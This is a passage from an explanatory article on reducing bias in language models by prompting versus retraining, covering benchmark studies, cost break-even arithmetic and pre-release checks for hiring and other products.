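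The comparisons also examine bias about people rather than brands. The closest evidence on commercial bias comes from *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 37.4% to 57.8%, while the measure of popularity bias moved only from −0.895 to −0.845. Different prompts, including a warning about bias, changed accuracy little and inconsistently. A correction that modeled popularity raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.0% to 76.1%. A larger model or a warning may therefore not be enough to weaken a preference for famous brands.

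### Why bias in the base model still matters

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), published a month before BiasFreeBench, seems to contradict it. The paper found that a model's original biases predict its biases under a prompt, and that no debiasing prompt consistently breaks this link.

For each of the 40 occupations in the WinoBias sentences, they measured how much more often each model chose that occupation when the sentence contained "he" than when it contained "she". They did this once with the model continuing the text and once with a multiple-choice prompt. The correlation between the two sets of biases was at least 0.94 in all four models.

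A correlation measures how closely two patterns match, not how large the biases are. Suppose a model's bias is +40 points for carpenters, +20 for drivers, −20 for cashiers and −40 for nurses. A prompt that cuts every figure by three-quarters leaves +10, +5, −5 and −10. The average size of the bias falls from 30 points to 7.5, but the correlation between the original and reduced figures is exactly 1.

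The same thing happened with real prompts, though less clearly. The table shows the average absolute bias in percentage points and the bias's correlation with the original pattern. Li and colleagues derived the causal prompts from their diagram. The "reversed stereotypes" prompt includes claims such as that all drummers are women.

| Model | Prompt | Size of bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
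| Falcon 40B | Ordinary | 28.2 | 0.97 |
| Falcon 40B | Causal | 18.0 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | Causal | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 70B | Ordinary | 9.9 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 70B | Causal | 6.0 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 70B | Reversed stereotypes | 29.0 | −0.80 |

In Falcon, the causal prompts removed about a third of the bias but hardly changed its pattern. A benchmark that measures the size of the bias would show an improvement, while a study of correlations would show that the bias persisted, and both would be correct. A low correlation is a poor goal because, as the last row shows, reversing the stereotypes broke the correlation with the original pattern but nearly tripled the bias.

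However, the disagreement is also partly about how much prompts reduce bias. Several common debiasing prompts, including ones that ask the model to reconsider its answer, left Llama 3 8B's bias between 25.8 and 29.6 points. On BBQ, a similar request almost eliminated the group effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and two-thirds of the model's answers became "unknown". A prompt that reduces bias by making the model decline to answer may have little effect on a task where it has to choose.

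Some of the reduction in Falcon's bias may also be a side effect of worse answers. Its accuracy on sentences with a clear answer fell from 92.8% to 77.1% with the causal prompts. The choices of a model that makes more random mistakes depend less on everything in the sentence, including the pronoun.

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should build fairer models before anyone adds a prompt. This is sensible, but they didn't test any retraining meant to remove bias. They did compare two models before and after instruction tuning, the general training that makes a model follow requests. The average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon, but this training also left the pattern of bias in place, with before-and-after correlations of 0.99 and 0.98.

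When testing either remedy, a developer should look hardest for remaining bias where the original model was most biased, for example about carpenters and nurses. The developer can also use this pattern to predict which biases are likely to return if somebody removes the prompt.

### A procedure for choosing

The evidence favors trying prompts first, but benchmark scores leave out much of what matters to a particular developer. Five questions settle most cases:

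1. Who controls the weights? A company that rents a model can change the input, and perhaps use a fine-tuning service if the provider sells one. With an open-weight model, it can also retrain or edit activations.
2. Does the task need the attribute? If it doesn't, the company should redact it, along with any proxies it can remove without losing relevant information. Only redaction guarantees that the name itself has no effect. If the task does need the attribute, as when a medical chatbot needs a patient's sex, the choice is between an instruction and retraining on pairs.
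3. Can anyone else remove the added prompt? A firm that runs its own résumé screener controls every request. A developer that publishes its weights controls none of them, because people who download the model can leave the prompt out. Retraining is then the better choice, although a downloader can weaken that correction too by training the model further.
4. Is the claim about the model or the product? A prompt can support a claim about the product, but not about the model inside it.
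5. What will the remedy cost over its useful life, including the tests?

A shop that rents a model to recommend skin cream, for example, can't change the weights, so it has to work with the input. If it wants recommendations to depend only on specifications, it can replace brand names with labels such as "Product A". If it thinks reputation is useful evidence, it has to keep the names and can add an instruction to flag lesser-known products that are equally good. Any promise it makes to customers about bias should cover only its own service, because another shop with the same model could add an instruction to favor a sponsor.

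Developers' own tests show that a model can behave differently in a product than it does alone. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved Claude Mythos 5.1's behavior in the app.

Combining the two remedies often makes sense, because changing a prompt is quicker than retraining. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), which studies biases in models that grade other models' answers, notes that a prompt can cover a new type of bias as soon as someone describes it, while a fine-tuned bias detector needs new labeled examples. Anthropic used both remedies for a different safety problem, after Claude Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and said it was also working on the problem in training.

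### When retraining becomes cheaper

A prompt costs a little on every call, while retraining costs more at the start. Leaving other expenses aside,

break-even number of calls = cost of retraining / extra cost of the prompt per call

Suppose retraining costs $2,000 and the prompt adds $0.0002 per call. Retraining then breaks even after 10 million calls. A firm that scores 100,000 résumés a year would pay $20 a year for the prompt, so it would need 100 years to recover the cost of retraining. A company whose chatbot handles a million calls a day would recover it in ten days.

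These figures are illustrative, and the real ones depend mostly on how much the prompt makes the model write. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Vals AI. At those prices, $0.0002 pays for 20 input tokens, about one short sentence, but four output tokens.

Xu and colleagues counted the tokens that Llama 3.1 8B used on the BBQ questions. The table combines their counts with the Fable 5.1 prices and keeps the $2,000 cost of retraining.

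| Method | Extra input tokens per call | Extra output tokens per call | Extra cost per call | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Awareness | 12 | 0 | $0.00012 | 17 million calls |
| Chain-of-thought | 22 | 54 | $0.0029 | 690,000 calls |
| Self-Help | 172 | 203 | $0.012 | 170,000 calls |

The cheapest method breaks even about 100 times later than the most expensive. But it also did almost nothing for Llama on BBQ, so a developer should compare only methods that pass the same test. (Fable 5.1's weights are private, and the prices here only show the scale. A company that runs a small model on its own computers would probably pay much less per token, which would move the break-even point further away.)

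The formula leaves out the cost of collecting training examples and of testing and hosting the new weights. The company also has to repeat this work when it switches to a new model. If it switches every six months, it needs to make the 10 million calls within that time, or about 55,000 a day. It has to retest prompts after a switch too, but it usually doesn't need new training examples for them.

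### Checks before release

The main check on either remedy is to measure the original effect again, using the same definition, in contexts that were not used to design the remedy. For a hiring model, that means new résumés, names, jobs and employers.

A test that finds no significant effect may be too small to detect one. The developer can decide in advance that, say, an effect of up to 2 percentage points in either direction is acceptable, and approve the remedy only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within that range. If about half the answers to a yes-or-no question are yes, an interval of plus or minus 1 point takes about 19,200 independent answers per group. If the answers are paired and the two answers differ in only 6% of pairs, about 2,300 pairs are enough.

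The new contexts should also vary the format. Adding realistic company details brought back bias in hiring prompts that had passed a simple test, and Kondapally and colleagues found that neither fine-tuning nor an instruction reliably reduced dialect bias when a model compared two texts side by side. *DeFrame* (2026) adds that debiasing methods often overlook changes in how a question is worded or framed. A developer can test the effect of framing by asking the model who deserves an interview, and then who should be turned down.

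The next consideration is the effect on other attributes, since a remedy for one can make another worse. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used DPO on BBQ's gender questions to reduce gender bias in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Overall accuracy improved for most of BBQ's other categories. But on unanswerable questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell significantly in all three models. This decline was not visible in overall accuracy because that figure also included questions with a clear answer. On the unanswerable questions, the models more often named a person when they should have declined, though not necessarily the stereotyped one.

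Reducing one bias can also reduce others as a side effect. Xu and colleagues found that DPO trained on gender alone did about as well across BBQ's categories as DPO trained on every type of bias in their data. Raj and colleagues also trained on gender alone and reduced bias on other attributes by up to 14.8%. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports both good and bad side effects. Since nobody can yet reliably predict which will occur, the developer has to test each attribute that matters in the product and report results separately for questions with and without a clear answer.

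Evaluations should count refusals separately from answers, and for each group. If a remedy makes a loan adviser decline to answer 30% of questions from one group and 10% from another, equal treatment in the remaining answers does little to make up for that gap. An equal rise in refusals for everyone also makes the adviser less useful, but it would count as an improvement on a test made up only of unanswerable questions.

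The last check, for both prompts and retraining, is task quality. Xu and colleagues tested general abilities only after retraining. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, measured how prompts affect accuracy. They gave Llama 3.1 70B BBQ questions with an added instruction to avoid bias. The average bias score fell from 0.031 to 0.014, but accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell from 87% to 77%. Their own method has the model answer as a member of each group and as a neutral person, discuss the answers over three rounds and then decide. It lowered the bias score to 0.005 and kept accuracy at 87%, but it takes 13 model calls per question.

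In hiring, task quality includes the share of applicants who get an interview and how well the model ranks people with different qualifications.
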